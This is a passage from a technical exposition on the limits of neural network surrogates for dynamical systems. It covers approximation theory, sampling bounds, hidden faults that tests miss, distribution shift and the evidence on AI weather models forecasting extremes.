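The worked example lacks fading memory once we give it an input u, so that dx/dt = x − x³ + u. If the state starts at 0 and u is 0.1 for one unit of time and 0 afterwards, the state rises to about 0.17 during that time and then tends to 1. If u is −0.1 at first instead, the state tends to −1. The two inputs are identical after the first unit of time, yet the outputs end up 2 units apart. Any switch or memory cell is designed to behave this way. Aguiar (2024) notes in *Learning flow functions* that standard models of biological neurons also lack fading memory of their input currents.

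### How much a network has to store

Wang, Li and Li (2023), in *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, ask which systems recurrent networks can approximate stably. They call an approximation stable if one can disturb the weights by some fixed amount, however large the networks get, without a sudden jump in the error. They measure a system's memory by switching on a constant input and recording how fast the output is still changing after a time t. For a standard type of recurrent network, they prove that stable approximation is possible only if this memory decays exponentially. For systems whose memory fades more slowly, accurate networks may exist, but they become ever more sensitive to their weights, like the two-unit tanh network for x − x³. Wang and colleagues argue that gradient-based training needs stability to find a network.

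The amount of information is a further obstacle. The metric entropy of a class of systems is the number of bits needed to single out any member of the class to within a tolerance ε. It is a limit on every method of description, not just on neural networks. Pan, Hutter and Bölcskei (2024), in *Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, study systems for which

|output difference now| ≤ the largest value of w(s) × |input difference s steps ago|,

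where the weights w(s) fall to zero as s grows. They prove that recurrent networks need no more bits than the best possible method, up to the rate at which the number grows, if the weights fall exponentially or like a power of s.

Even the best possible approximation needs an enormous number of bits. For a rough count, let the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and divide the range of each past input into pieces so small that moving within one changes the output by no more than ε. The input from s steps ago, which has weight w(s), needs about w(s)/ε pieces. Multiplying the numbers of pieces gives the number of distinct input histories, and each history requires about one bit. If the weights halve at every step and ε is 1/1024, the product is 2¹⁰ × 2⁹ × … × 2, or 2⁵⁵ bits, which is about 4.5 petabytes. If the weights instead fall like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the number of bits has more than 440 digits.

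These counts ignore constants and describe the hardest systems in each class. A simple system such as a leaky tank takes only a few numbers to describe. But somebody who knows only that a system has fading memory can't rule out the hard cases. (The result for power-law memory doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, since Pan and colleagues store the weights ever more precisely as ε shrinks, while stable approximation requires a fixed margin for error.)

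### Which systems the theorems cover, and for how long

For systems in which the effects of the starting state and old inputs fade, the theorems' guarantees hold for all time. These systems include many machines near a single stable operating point, and the worked example between 0.9 and 2. For other systems with a smooth f, the guarantees hold only over a finite horizon, and the network size the proofs require can grow exponentially with that horizon. This second group includes the worked example as a whole and chaotic systems, whose nearby trajectories keep separating.

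These theorems are all still existence results, and Jiang and colleagues call universal approximation results for sequence models "minimal guarantees" of general applicability.

The Grönwall bound and the bound ε/c are more useful in practice because they hold for any network, including a trained one. An engineer who knew that a trained network's uniform error was 0.02, and who knew L, μ or c for the true system, could work out how far to trust the network's trajectories without using the universal approximation theorem.

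## Can training find the network that the theorem promises?

The trajectory bounds are useful only if the network's uniform error is small. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but an engineer has to train one on a finite set of measurements, using an algorithm that may stop well short of the best fit.

### Three sources of error

Suppose the engineer has fixed the size of the network. Let N_best be the network of that size closest to f, N_fit the one that fits the readings best, and N the one that training actually produces. Then

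f − N = (f − N_best) + (N_best − N_fit) + (N_fit − N).

The gap f − N_best is the approximation error, which would remain even with perfect data and perfect training. The sampling error, N_best − N_fit, arises because the readings cover only finitely many states. The optimisation error, N_fit − N, arises because training may not find the best fit. (Theorists often use only two parts. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, describe the usual split into approximation and generalisation error, which takes for granted that the optimiser succeeds.)

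The universal approximation theorem concerns only the approximation error, which a large enough network can make as small as we like. A larger network doesn't reduce the other two errors and may increase them. For x − x³, 49 hidden units bring the approximation error below 0.01. But with only ten readings, many networks of that size fit all ten exactly and give different values between them, so the data don't determine which of these networks N_fit should be.

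### What trained networks achieve

In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) measured the total error on functions with known formulas. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of many sizes, mostly on up to about 1,000 exact readings, and repeated each run 20 times with new readings. For comparison, they fitted polynomials by compressed sensing, which searches about 3,000 candidate polynomials for a combination in which only a few contribute much.

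One target was a very smooth function of eight variables, exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64). In theory, networks can approximate it as efficiently as polynomials can. In the experiment, compressed sensing reached nearly eight digits of accuracy, while no trained network got beyond three. These figures are based on relative root-mean-square errors, estimated from almost 1.9 million test points, so they don't directly measure the largest error.

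The networks did better on rougher targets. On a less smooth function of eight variables, compressed sensing had an error of about 2%, and the best networks had about a fifth of that. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a slanted plane, the polynomials failed to converge in two or more variables, while the networks reached up to two digits of accuracy.

Two digits is still poor, because an excellent network for the jump is easy to write down. In one variable it is

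ReLU(x/ε) − ReLU(x/ε − 1),

which has five nonzero weights and differs from the jump only between 0 and ε. Training never came close to it. Adcock and Dexter suggest that their weights started near zero and moved in ever smaller steps, so they may never have grown as large as 1/ε. If so, this is optimisation error, since a tiny network with almost no approximation error was there to be found.

The choice of algorithm also made a big difference. On a function of one variable with 750 readings, plain stochastic gradient descent missed the target loss in all 20 runs, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes, reached it within 14,000 passes in all 20.

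A tiny training loss doesn't guarantee a good network. Adcock and Dexter show a network with 20 hidden layers of 200 units that fitted noise-free readings with a mean squared error of 0.0000005 but had a sharp spike between two of the readings. A network with 800 units per layer had several such spikes. According to the universal approximation theorem, the wider network's best possible approximation is at least as good as the narrower network's, but training found a worse one.

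These experiments cover one kind of network and one loss function, and Adcock and Dexter expect some other set-ups to do better. The experiments can't show whether an improved training method would close the gap entirely.

### A limit on every method

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, proved that if all we know about a function f is that networks approximate it well, no method can close the gap between the uniform error that networks can achieve and the uniform error that we can achieve by learning f from samples.

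They consider functions of d variables that are easy for networks in the following sense: for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights has a uniform error of at most n^(−α). If α is 2, a network with ten weights is within 0.01 of f and one with a hundred weights is within 0.0001. It would be natural to expect that about n readings are enough to determine n weights. But however large α is, any method needs at least on the order of

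ε^(−d)

readings to guarantee a uniform error of ε for every function in the class. For a rigid body with twelve state variables and a tolerance of 0.01, this is 10²⁴ readings, ignoring constants, even if a network with ten weights would do the job.

"Any method" covers stochastic gradient descent, Adam, methods that make random choices and methods that don't use networks at all, because the proof's only assumption about the method is that it uses the values of f at finitely many states. Limiting the size of the weights, as engineers often do during training, doesn't remove the problem. If the class allows networks of unlimited depth, the number of readings needed grows faster than any power of 1/ε. The proof does require networks with at least two hidden layers, and Grohs and Voigtlaender leave open whether a similar limit holds for a single hidden layer, the setting of the classical theorem.

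### Hiding a spike between the readings

The proof relies on small networks that are zero almost everywhere. In one variable, three ReLU units make a triangular spike of height 1 centred at y, with sides that reach zero at a distance w:

ReLU((x − y)/w + 1) − 2 ReLU((x − y)/w) + ReLU((x − y)/w − 1).

For d variables, the network adds up one such spike per variable, subtracts d − 1, and passes the result through one more ReLU unit. If any variable is at least w from the centre, its spike is zero and the other d − 1 spikes are at most 1 each, so the sum is at most d − 1 and the output is zero. The network is therefore zero outside a cube with sides of length 2w. With twelve variables, it has 37 hidden units.

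Suppose someone takes a million exact readings of an unknown f of twelve variables, each between 0 and 1, and draws a cube with sides of length 0.298 centered on each reading. Even if no two cubes overlap, they cover less than half the space, since 1,000,000 × 0.298¹² is about 0.49. So more than half of all states differ from every reading by more than 0.149 in at least one variable. A spike centered at one of these states, with w = 0.149 and a height of 0.149, has a slope of at most 1 in any one variable, so it isn't steep.

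The spike is zero at all million readings, and so is the same spike turned upside down. A method that receives only zeros must give the same answer in both cases. But the two functions differ by 0.298 at the centre, so the answer is wrong by at least 0.149 for one of them. Choosing each reading based on earlier ones doesn't help, because readings of zero don't show where to take the next one.

In general, M readings leave an empty cube with sides on the order of M^(−1/d). If the slope is limited, the height of a spike hidden in that cube shrinks in proportion to the sides. The unavoidable error is therefore also on the order of M^(−1/d), and reducing it to ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) readings. This version of the argument, with a single spike at a random place, follows Grohs and colleagues. The full proof must also keep the spike low enough that zero is an adequate approximation for networks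 too small to represent it, since otherwise the spike would not belong to the class.

In the proof, f has a spike that the trained network misses, whereas in Adcock and Dexter's experiments f was smooth and the trained network had the spike. The uniform error is large in both cases, and the spike can't be detected from the readings.

### The limit in numbers

The result by Grohs and Voigtlaender gives only the order of growth. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, worked out an explicit number. Suppose we know that f is itself a ReLU network with L layers, at most 3d units per layer and no weight larger than c. To guarantee a uniform error of 1/1024, any method needs at least

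M ≥ 2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

readings. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7 this comes to about 10¹⁶⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

That example is a somewhat unfair test, because some networks with these weights and layers have outputs above 10 trillion, and 1/1024 is an extremely fine tolerance on that scale. But classes with much smaller outputs also require an impractical number of readings. With the twelve variables of a rigid body, two hidden layers and no weight above 1, outputs stay below 17,000, and the bound is still about 2 × 10²² readings. Collecting that many at a million per second would take about 600 million years.

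Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound with the same dependence on ε. Networks with bounded weights have a bounded Lipschitz constant, so a lookup table that returns the nearest reading on a fine enough grid can achieve any tolerance ε with on the order of ε^(−d) readings. No training method can therefore guarantee a better dependence on ε for this class than a lookup table does.

The bound concerns only the number of readings and assumes unlimited computing power. Finding the best fit can also be hard. Berner and colleagues cite a 1992 result that the problem is NP-complete for certain architectures, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

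An experiment in one variable illustrates the difference between average and uniform error. A network trained on 1,000 values of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) had an average error of 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much.

The sampling limit doesn't explain this result, because with one variable ε^(−d) is only 1/ε. The second derivative of the target is at most about 2,500 in absolute value, and the largest gap between 1,000 random readings on an interval of length 1 is usually below 0.01. By the formula for joining dots, straight lines between the same readings would then be off by at most about 0.03. So the data contained enough information for a much more accurate model than the network that training produced.

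A larger experiment, with 8,640 training runs, used networks with random weights as targets. With 100 readings in one variable, the largest error in the hardest case was 0.0027, about ten times the average error. Narrow spikes in the target that the readings missed caused this error. Spikes like those in the proof therefore also occur in networks that nobody designed to have them, although random weights are an odd model of a physical system.

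### Average accuracy is far cheaper

Like the narrow spike in x − x³, a hidden spike barely affects an average. The twelve-variable spike fills less than a two-millionth of the volume, so missing it adds at most about 0.0001 to the root-mean-square error. But if an error affects a large share of the states, some of the random readings will almost certainly land on it, and training can correct it.

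The number of readings needed for a small average error is therefore much lower. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that, for functions that networks approximate very efficiently, little more than ε^(−2) readings can be enough for a root-mean-square error of ε, whatever the number of variables. With ε = 0.01 that is about 10,000 readings, compared with 10²⁴ for the uniform error in twelve variables, again ignoring constants. Barron's bound on the mean squared error of fitted networks is a similar result.

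Grohs and colleagues also prove that, with M readings of a function of d variables, the root-mean-square error can't be guaranteed to fall faster than about M^(−1/2−1/d). When d is large, this is close to the 1/√M rate of random sampling, so halving the error takes about four times as many readings, however efficiently networks can represent the function. Grohs and Voigtlaender stress that their positive result shows only that some method exists, and that method may take far too long to run.

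This matches people's experience with surrogates. A network trained on plenty of data from its working conditions often predicts well on average, as the theory gives reason to expect. The theory gives no comparable reason to expect a small error everywhere, and a test set drawn the same way as the training data would usually miss the spike too.

### Why polynomials don't have this gap

A polynomial of degree at most k in one variable is zero at no more than k states, unless it is zero everywhere. So if two such polynomials agree at k + 1 states, they are the same polynomial, and neither can have a spike between those states that the other lacks. If f is known to be a polynomial of degree at most three, four exact readings determine it at every state. For example, readings of 6, 0, 0 and −6 at −2, −1, 1 and 2 imply that f is x − x³.

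The same holds for functions that polynomials only approximate. A polynomial of degree n has on the order of n^d coefficients. If such polynomials come within n^(−α) of f, a classical result that Grohs and Voigtlaender cite shows that about n^d readings are enough to achieve that accuracy. Smoother functions therefore need fewer readings. But for the network classes, the exponent in ε^(−d) never improves, even when very small networks can approximate the function.

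The flexibility that makes networks efficient also causes this gap. The adaptable units that Barron's theorem relies on can also form a spike anywhere with a few dozen weights, while a polynomial would need a very high degree to do the same.

### Surrogates for whole fields

The state of the atmosphere is a set of functions, such as the temperature and pressure at every point, rather than a short list of numbers. Researchers build surrogates for such systems with neural operators, which take a function as input and return another function. A single training example may be a full simulation, so the number of examples matters even more.

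Grohs and colleagues showed that the gap also exists for two common kinds of network that take functions as input, deep operator networks and a family that includes the Fourier neural operator. An input function has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so you can guess the result by letting d grow without limit in the bounds above. For the root-mean-square error, M^(−1/2−1/d) becomes M^(−1/2), and no method can guarantee a faster rate. For the uniform error over a compact set of input functions, no method can guarantee a rate of any negative power of M, even one as slow as M^(−0.001).

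They conclude that the practical limit on learning operators comes from how much information a finite dataset contains, not from what the models can represent. Their result for average errors assumes inputs that vary in infinitely many independent directions. If an application's inputs vary in only a few, the finite-dimensional bounds apply instead.

### What extra knowledge escapes the limit

These theorems show that any given method does badly on at least one function in a class, but that function may look nothing like one that describes a vehicle or a chemical plant. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether such failures are typical. They also expect that extending their results to other activation functions would need substantially new methods of proof.

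Grohs and Voigtlaender write that their findings "disqualify deep learning based methods" where high uniform accuracy matters, "at least if the only available information" is that networks approximate the function well. Engineers usually also know something about the physics of the system they are modelling, and the bound does not apply if they have the right kind of knowledge.

We can guarantee a uniform error of ε only if no two functions that agree with everything we know about f, including the readings, differ by more than 2ε at any state. If two of them did, any estimate at that state would be more than ε away from at least one of them, and either could be f. When the condition holds, every such function is within 2ε of f, and the midpoint between their highest and lowest values at each state is within ε of f. Useful knowledge therefore has to rule out functions that match the readings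 but are far from f between them.

A Lipschitz constant rules out steep spikes, which makes some guarantee possible, but the number of readings needed for error ε in d variables still grows like ε^(−d). The twelve-variable spike had a slope of at most 1 in every variable, and still none of the million readings fell on it.

Bounds on higher derivatives help much more. If f has s bounded derivatives, on the order of ε^(−d/s) readings are enough, which is the same order as the number of hidden units.

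The strongest smoothness condition that Adcock and Dexter consider is that f is analytic on the region and at nearby complex values of its variables. The error of a suitable polynomial with k terms then falls exponentially in k^(1/d), and compressed sensing can find such a polynomial without anyone choosing the terms in advance. Adcock and Dexter prove that some network architecture, with a suitable training procedure, achieves the same accuracy from the same number of readings. Training can therefore provably find a good network for a large and useful class of functions.

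However, their procedure makes the network imitate polynomials. Berner and colleagues point out that this kind of approach fixes most of the weights before training starts, which is very different from how people normally use deep learning. The guarantee is also no better than the one for compressed sensing, and both methods do badly on functions with jumps.

Knowing the form of the equation is better still. If we know from physics that the rate of change is ax + bx³, with a and b unknown, two exact readings are enough to find them. A rate of 0 at x = 1 gives a + b = 0, and a rate of −6 at x = 2 gives 2a + 8b = −6, so a = 1 and b = −1. If the engineer left out a term for dry friction or an impact, the same calculation still gives definite values for a and b, but the equation is wrong.

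In each of these cases the guarantee comes from an assumption about the system and is only as reliable as that assumption. The universal approximation theorem can't replace the assumption, because it holds for every continuous function, including those that spike between the readings, so it rules none of them out.

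## Why does a small test error say little about the worst case?

Training alone guarantees little, so engineers test the trained network on readings they held back. A large error confined to a narrow range of inputs barely affects the average test error, and a random test can miss it entirely.

Suppose that training on the worked example produces a model N that equals x − x³ everywhere except for a triangular error of depth 1, centred at 0.5. The fault runs from 0.49998 to 0.50002, which is one hundred-thousandth of the interval from −2 to 2. The square of such an error averages 1/3 over the base of the triangle, so the mean squared error over the whole interval is 1/3 × 0.00001, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. If an engineer draws 10,000 test states evenly at random from the interval, the chance that all of them miss the fault is

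(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

So nine times out of ten, the engineer measures an error of exactly zero.

The fault reverses the flow, as the wider spike at 0.5 did in the earlier example. Every trajectory that starts between 0 and the fault must reach the fault, and in the model these trajectories stop there, at about 0.49999, instead of going on to 1. They start from 12.5% of the states in the interval, so a fault in 0.001% of the states gives the wrong final state for 12.5% of the starting states.

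The engineer would need about 300,000 test states to have a 95% chance of hitting the fault. A fault a tenth as wide would require about 3 million test states and would still stop the same trajectories.

The example is extreme. The sides of the fault have a slope of 50,000, which a limit on the network's weights might rule out. A simulation with time steps of 0.01 moves almost 0.004 per step near 0.5, about a hundred times the width of the fault, so it would usually jump over the fault and get the right answer by luck. With several state variables, most trajectories can also go around a small fault. But the engineer can't tell from the test result whether such a fault exists, or whether it lies somewhere that matters.

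### What a clean test does support

A clean test still limits how common failures are likely to be. Suppose the model fails at a state if its error there exceeds a chosen tolerance, and all 10,000 test states pass. If failures made up a share p of the distribution that the test states came from, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is just under 0.05 for p = 0.0003. So we can say with 95% confidence that failures make up at most about 0.03% of that distribution. For n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n.

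This argument works for any model and any number of state variables, and it requires no knowledge of f. However, the test states must be independent and not used in training or in choosing between models. Neighbouring readings from one recording are nearly identical, so 10,000 readings from 100 trajectories are closer to 100 tests than to 10,000. If all 100 trajectories pass, the upper limit on the share of trajectories that fail is still about 3%.

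The hidden fault covers 0.001% of the interval, far below the limit of 0.03%, so the clean result and the fault are perfectly compatible.

The limit also applies only to how common failures are, not how large. Suppose the model is off by 100 on 0.03% of the distribution and exact everywhere else. Its true mean squared error is 3, yet about one in twenty tests of 10,000 states would miss the failures and give a measured error of zero. To put a limit on the size of the failures, the engineer needs more information, such as a Lipschitz constant for the error.

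### Two bad starting states near a corner

Nobody plants faults in real networks, but they turn up anyway. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, trained a network on 10,500 trajectories of the system

dx₁/dt = −0.05x₁, dx₂/dt = x₁² − x₂,

with both variables starting between −0.5 and 0.5. Given a starting state, the network predicts the next 50 states, 0.02 units of time apart. Its design follows Koopman operator theory, which represents a nonlinear system as a linear one with more variables.

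The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. Mathiesen and colleagues then searched the whole region for starting states where at least one predicted value was off by more than 0.1. The method they used proves that the error stays within 0.1 wherever it finds no such state. In under three minutes, it certified 99.03% of the region and found 29 counterexamples.

The 29 wrong outputs are less bad than they sound, because they all come from just two starting states. The network got many points along each trajectory wrong, and the method counts each one separately. Both starting states lie near a corner of the region, and Mathiesen and colleagues note that training data often include few points near corners. They suggest training more on the corners or on a larger region.

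The faulty part of the region could be much smaller than the uncertified 0.97%, because the method stops subdividing a box once it finds a counterexample inside. If the faulty part covered 0.01% of the region, 10,000 test states drawn uniformly at random would miss it about 37% of the time.

The validation error alone would have supported a much weaker conclusion, because a mean squared error of 0.002 is compatible with a fifth of all predictions being off by 0.1 (0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002). Over most of the region, the network was far more accurate than its average error implied, but in one corner its error exceeded the tolerance, which the average did not reveal.

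### A controller changes which states occur

A test result applies to the distribution that the test states came from, which is often past operation. But people build models to act on them, and their actions change which states the system visits. The model is then used on data from a different distribution than the data it was trained and tested on, a problem called distribution shift.

Left alone, a trajectory of the example system that starts at 0.3 rises past 0.5 and settles at 1. It spends only about 0.05 units of time within 0.01 of 0.5, so in a recording 10 units long, about 0.5% of the readings come from there. Now suppose an engineer adds an input u, so that dx/dt = x − x³ + u, and wants to hold the state at 0.5. A simple control law is

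u = −N(0.5) − 2(x − 0.5).

The constant −N(0.5) cancels the drift at the target, and the other term pushes the state back when it moves away. With an accurate model, the system settles at 0.5, and soon nearly every reading is within 0.01 of that value.

With the faulty model, the constant is 0.625 instead of −0.375, and the real system settles near 0.90. A random test state had one chance in 100,000 of falling in the faulty region, but this control law evaluates the model only at a single state in the middle of that region.

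We can adjust the limit that a clean test puts on the failure rate for some shifts of this kind. If no state is more than k times as common in use as in testing, failures are at most k times as common too. One in 200 evenly drawn test states lies within 0.01 of 0.5, so k is 200 for a controller that keeps the state spread evenly over that range, and the limit of 0.03% becomes 6%. If the system in use reaches states that the test could never have included, no finite k exists and the clean test gives no limit.

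Collecting new data under the controller and retraining helps, but the new model may lead to a new controller that visits different states again.

### A planner looks for plans that flatter the model

A planner simulates many candidate plans with the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. This favors plans whose predicted results are too good, even when the model has no bias on average.

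Suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good in reality, and that the model's errors in predicting their value are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A test on randomly chosen plans would show no bias. But the plan that looks best is the one with the largest error in its favour, and that error averages about 3.2. With 10 candidates it averages 1.5, and with 10,000 it averages 3.9. A more thorough search therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan more overoptimistic, though nobody has changed the model. (The effect is smaller when the plans differ a lot in their real value.)

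The hidden fault gives a more extreme example. Suppose the task is to hold the state anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 with as little input as possible. The right answer is 0.2, where an input of size 0.192 cancels the drift. But in the faulty model, a state just below 0.5 needs no input. A planner that searches finely enough picks this state because the model is wrong there, and the real system then drifts past 0.8 to 1.

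A planner that tries 10,000 random states would have only about a 23% chance of finding one in the fault that beats the right answer. But many planners repeat their search at every time step, so they may soon find such a state.

### Asking for accuracy where the task needs it

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish errors that would ruin a plan from errors that wouldn't matter. In *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning*, Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021) propose building this distinction into training. Their main example is a quadrotor that has to land precisely on a target. Close to the ground, the air pushed down by the rotors causes forces that are hard to derive from physics. These forces are minor away from surfaces, so a model can omit them and still be accurate on average.

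Zhang and colleagues train the model to minimise the average error over all the data while keeping the average error near the ground below a chosen limit. An engineer could instead give the data near the ground extra weight, but would have to guess how much. Their algorithm adjusts the weight during training according to how well the model meets that limit. They prove that the best value this approach achieves comes arbitrarily close to the ideal one, given enough samples and a rich enough class of networks. They tested the method in simulation on a moving mass with friction, a bouncing ball and the quadrotor landing.

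This is a good way to use a network's limited capacity, but it doesn't remove hidden faults, because the constraint is an average. If the engineer declares the range from 0.4 to 0.6 important in the worked example, the average size of the hidden fault's error over that range is 0.0001, which would satisfy almost any limit. Someone also has to know in advance which states will matter, and a planner may find others that matter.

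### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting provides the best large-scale evidence on how learned models perform in states outside their training data, because these models now compete with the leading physics-based ones and can be tested on decades of records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually well-controlled experiment with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global weather in six-hour steps. They removed strong storms from its training data to create artificial "gray swans", which are events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

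The full data covered 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which the sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a data set of the same size by removing other samples at random. They trained five copies of the network on each data set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures that fell below 970 hPa.

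The networks trained with strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they tended to make the storms too weak. The networks trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa, while nearly all the forecasts from the networks trained with strong storms fell below 970 hPa.

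However, all the networks performed about equally well on the usual measures: average error over the whole globe and over the tropics, forecasts of weak cyclones, and forecasts of the paths of strong ones. An engineer who relied on those scores would not have known that some of the networks would forecast a Category 5 storm as a moderate Category 3.

Checking whether the pressure was within the range of the training data wouldn't have helped either. The reduced training set contained many pressures below 988 hPa, but they came from storms outside the tropics, which are driven by different physical processes. It had no examples of low pressure combined with the winds and heat of a tropical storm.

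The networks did apply some of what they learned from strong storms in one ocean to similar storms in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific training data, the networks still forecast intensification there, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Removing strong storms only from the North Atlantic data gave a similar result.

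The experiment covers one model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues speculate that other AI weather models share the weakness because they learn in much the same way.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models and events. It compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. According to Physics World, the test data for 2020 alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES consistently forecast the records better than the AI models did. Zhongwei Zhang, the first author, says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that AI models tend to stay within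 past extremes "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

This looks like the cyclone result, but there is another explanation. Each of these AI models gives a single forecast, and training on squared error teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that temperatures of 36, 38 and 40 degrees are equally likely each day. The best forecast under squared error is the average, 38, yet it is 2 degrees too low on every day that reaches 40. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Beyond the record* and point out that the shortfall grows as we select more extreme days. A growing shortfall is therefore not enough to show that a model can't extrapolate.

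In their own test, they compared four AI systems with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Each AI system produces a set of possible forecasts, so it can give a record some probability even when the average forecast stays below it. The score uses only the part of each forecast beyond the local record, but it includes days when no record fell, so false alarms count as well as misses. Two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34% better for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold. By ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the AI systems did better and one did 29% worse.

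*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about heat for every region and forecast length it considers, and weather station measurements support it. Even the single-forecast models do better in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which recalibrates every model the same way before comparing how much information its forecasts contain about extremes. The choice of score explains much of the disagreement. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based models usually do better when the score counts only the extremes that happened, while AI models generally do better when the score penalises false alarms more than misses.

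So the claim of a general ceiling looks too strong. But a model can score better over all days and still forecast the worst ones less well, as the results in Van Velthoven and colleagues show. For heat far beyond the local record, the AI systems' advantage two days ahead grew to 55 to 62%. Only 28 readings in the year were that hot, some of them probably from the same heatwave, and on those readings the forecasts from one AI system, WeatherNext 2, were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. Its gain came from the other days, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Scoring only the 28 readings, however, unfairly favours a model that predicts extremes too often. For the most extreme cold, the AI systems also did better on the events themselves.

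*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested recent AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 for which the two could be compared, but it underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast. Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so such errors barely change a global average. Even an average taken near the storms can mislead. GenCast, another AI model, did better than FourCastNet 3 on average near cyclones but underestimated peak winds by more in the first days of the forecast.

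Forecasts of a cyclone's position can also fail in rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

None of the newer results directly contradicts the experiment with the missing storms. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather the model has learned from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also found this kind of transfer between oceans. A heat record in one country is a much easier test than a storm stronger than any in the training data. To find out whether probabilistic models pass the harder test, someone would have to remove the strong storms from the training data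 and retrain those models from scratch. FourCastNet takes little compute to train by the standards of the field, but each of the 25 copies in the original experiment still took about a week on four high-end processors.

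## Can a model be accurate at every step and wrong in the long run?

Even if an engineer has ruled out hidden faults and knows that the model's uniform error is at most 0.02, the model can still be wrong about where the system ends up. This happened with x − x³ + 0.02 when the state started at −0.01. The mirror image of that model,

N(x) = x − x³ − 0.02,

makes the same mistake from 0.01, where the true state tends to 1 and the model's to about −1.01. Short predictions hardly show the difference. After 0.1 units of time the two states are 0.002 apart, but in the end they are 2 apart.

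The starting states that lead to a given stable state form its basin of attraction. In the true system, the boundary between the two basins is at 0, and the model's error moves it to 0.02. The model therefore sends every starting state between 0 and 0.02 to the wrong side. These states make up only 0.5% of the interval.

A small error can reverse the direction of motion near a boundary because the true rate of change is close to zero there. The band of affected states is wider when the flow away from the boundary is weaker. The slope of x − x³ at 0 is 1, so an error of 0.02 moves the boundary by 0.02. If the slope were 0.1 and f were close to a straight line there, the same error would move it by 0.2.

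### Which features survive a small error

The model in this example still has two stable states with an unstable one between them. A system is structurally stable if every change to f that is small enough in both value and slope leaves the pattern of trajectories the same, apart from some continuous stretching of the state space. On the interval from −2 to 2, x − x³ is structurally stable because its slope is nonzero at all three resting states and the flow points inwards at both ends.

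The earlier example x − x³ + 0.01 sin(1000x), which has accurate values but wrong slopes, has five resting states near 0 instead of one. Two of them are stable, so a trajectory that starts at 0.003 settles at about 0.0035 instead of approaching 1.

A smooth error can also change the long-run behavior if it is too large. Subtracting a constant c from x − x³ brings the boundary and the upper stable state closer together, and at c ≈ 0.385 they meet and disappear. For any larger c, every trajectory ends up below −1.

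Some systems are not structurally stable. In suitable units, small swings of a frictionless pendulum follow dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, and they stay the same size forever. If a model adds 0.001v to the second equation, its error over one swing is tiny, but over 10,000 units of time its swings grow by a factor of about 150. Berry and Das (2024) point out in *Limits of Learning Dynamical Systems* that even in systems with few variables, a small change in f can abruptly change the sets that trajectories stay in.

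### Basins that nobody recorded

We can't expect a model to get a boundary right if all the data come from one side of it. Suppose every recorded trajectory of the example system starts above 0.1. A model that equals x − x³ above 0.1 and has the constant rate 0.099 below it fits them perfectly. But in this model every trajectory goes to 1, including those that should go to −1, so the model is wrong for half of all starting states.

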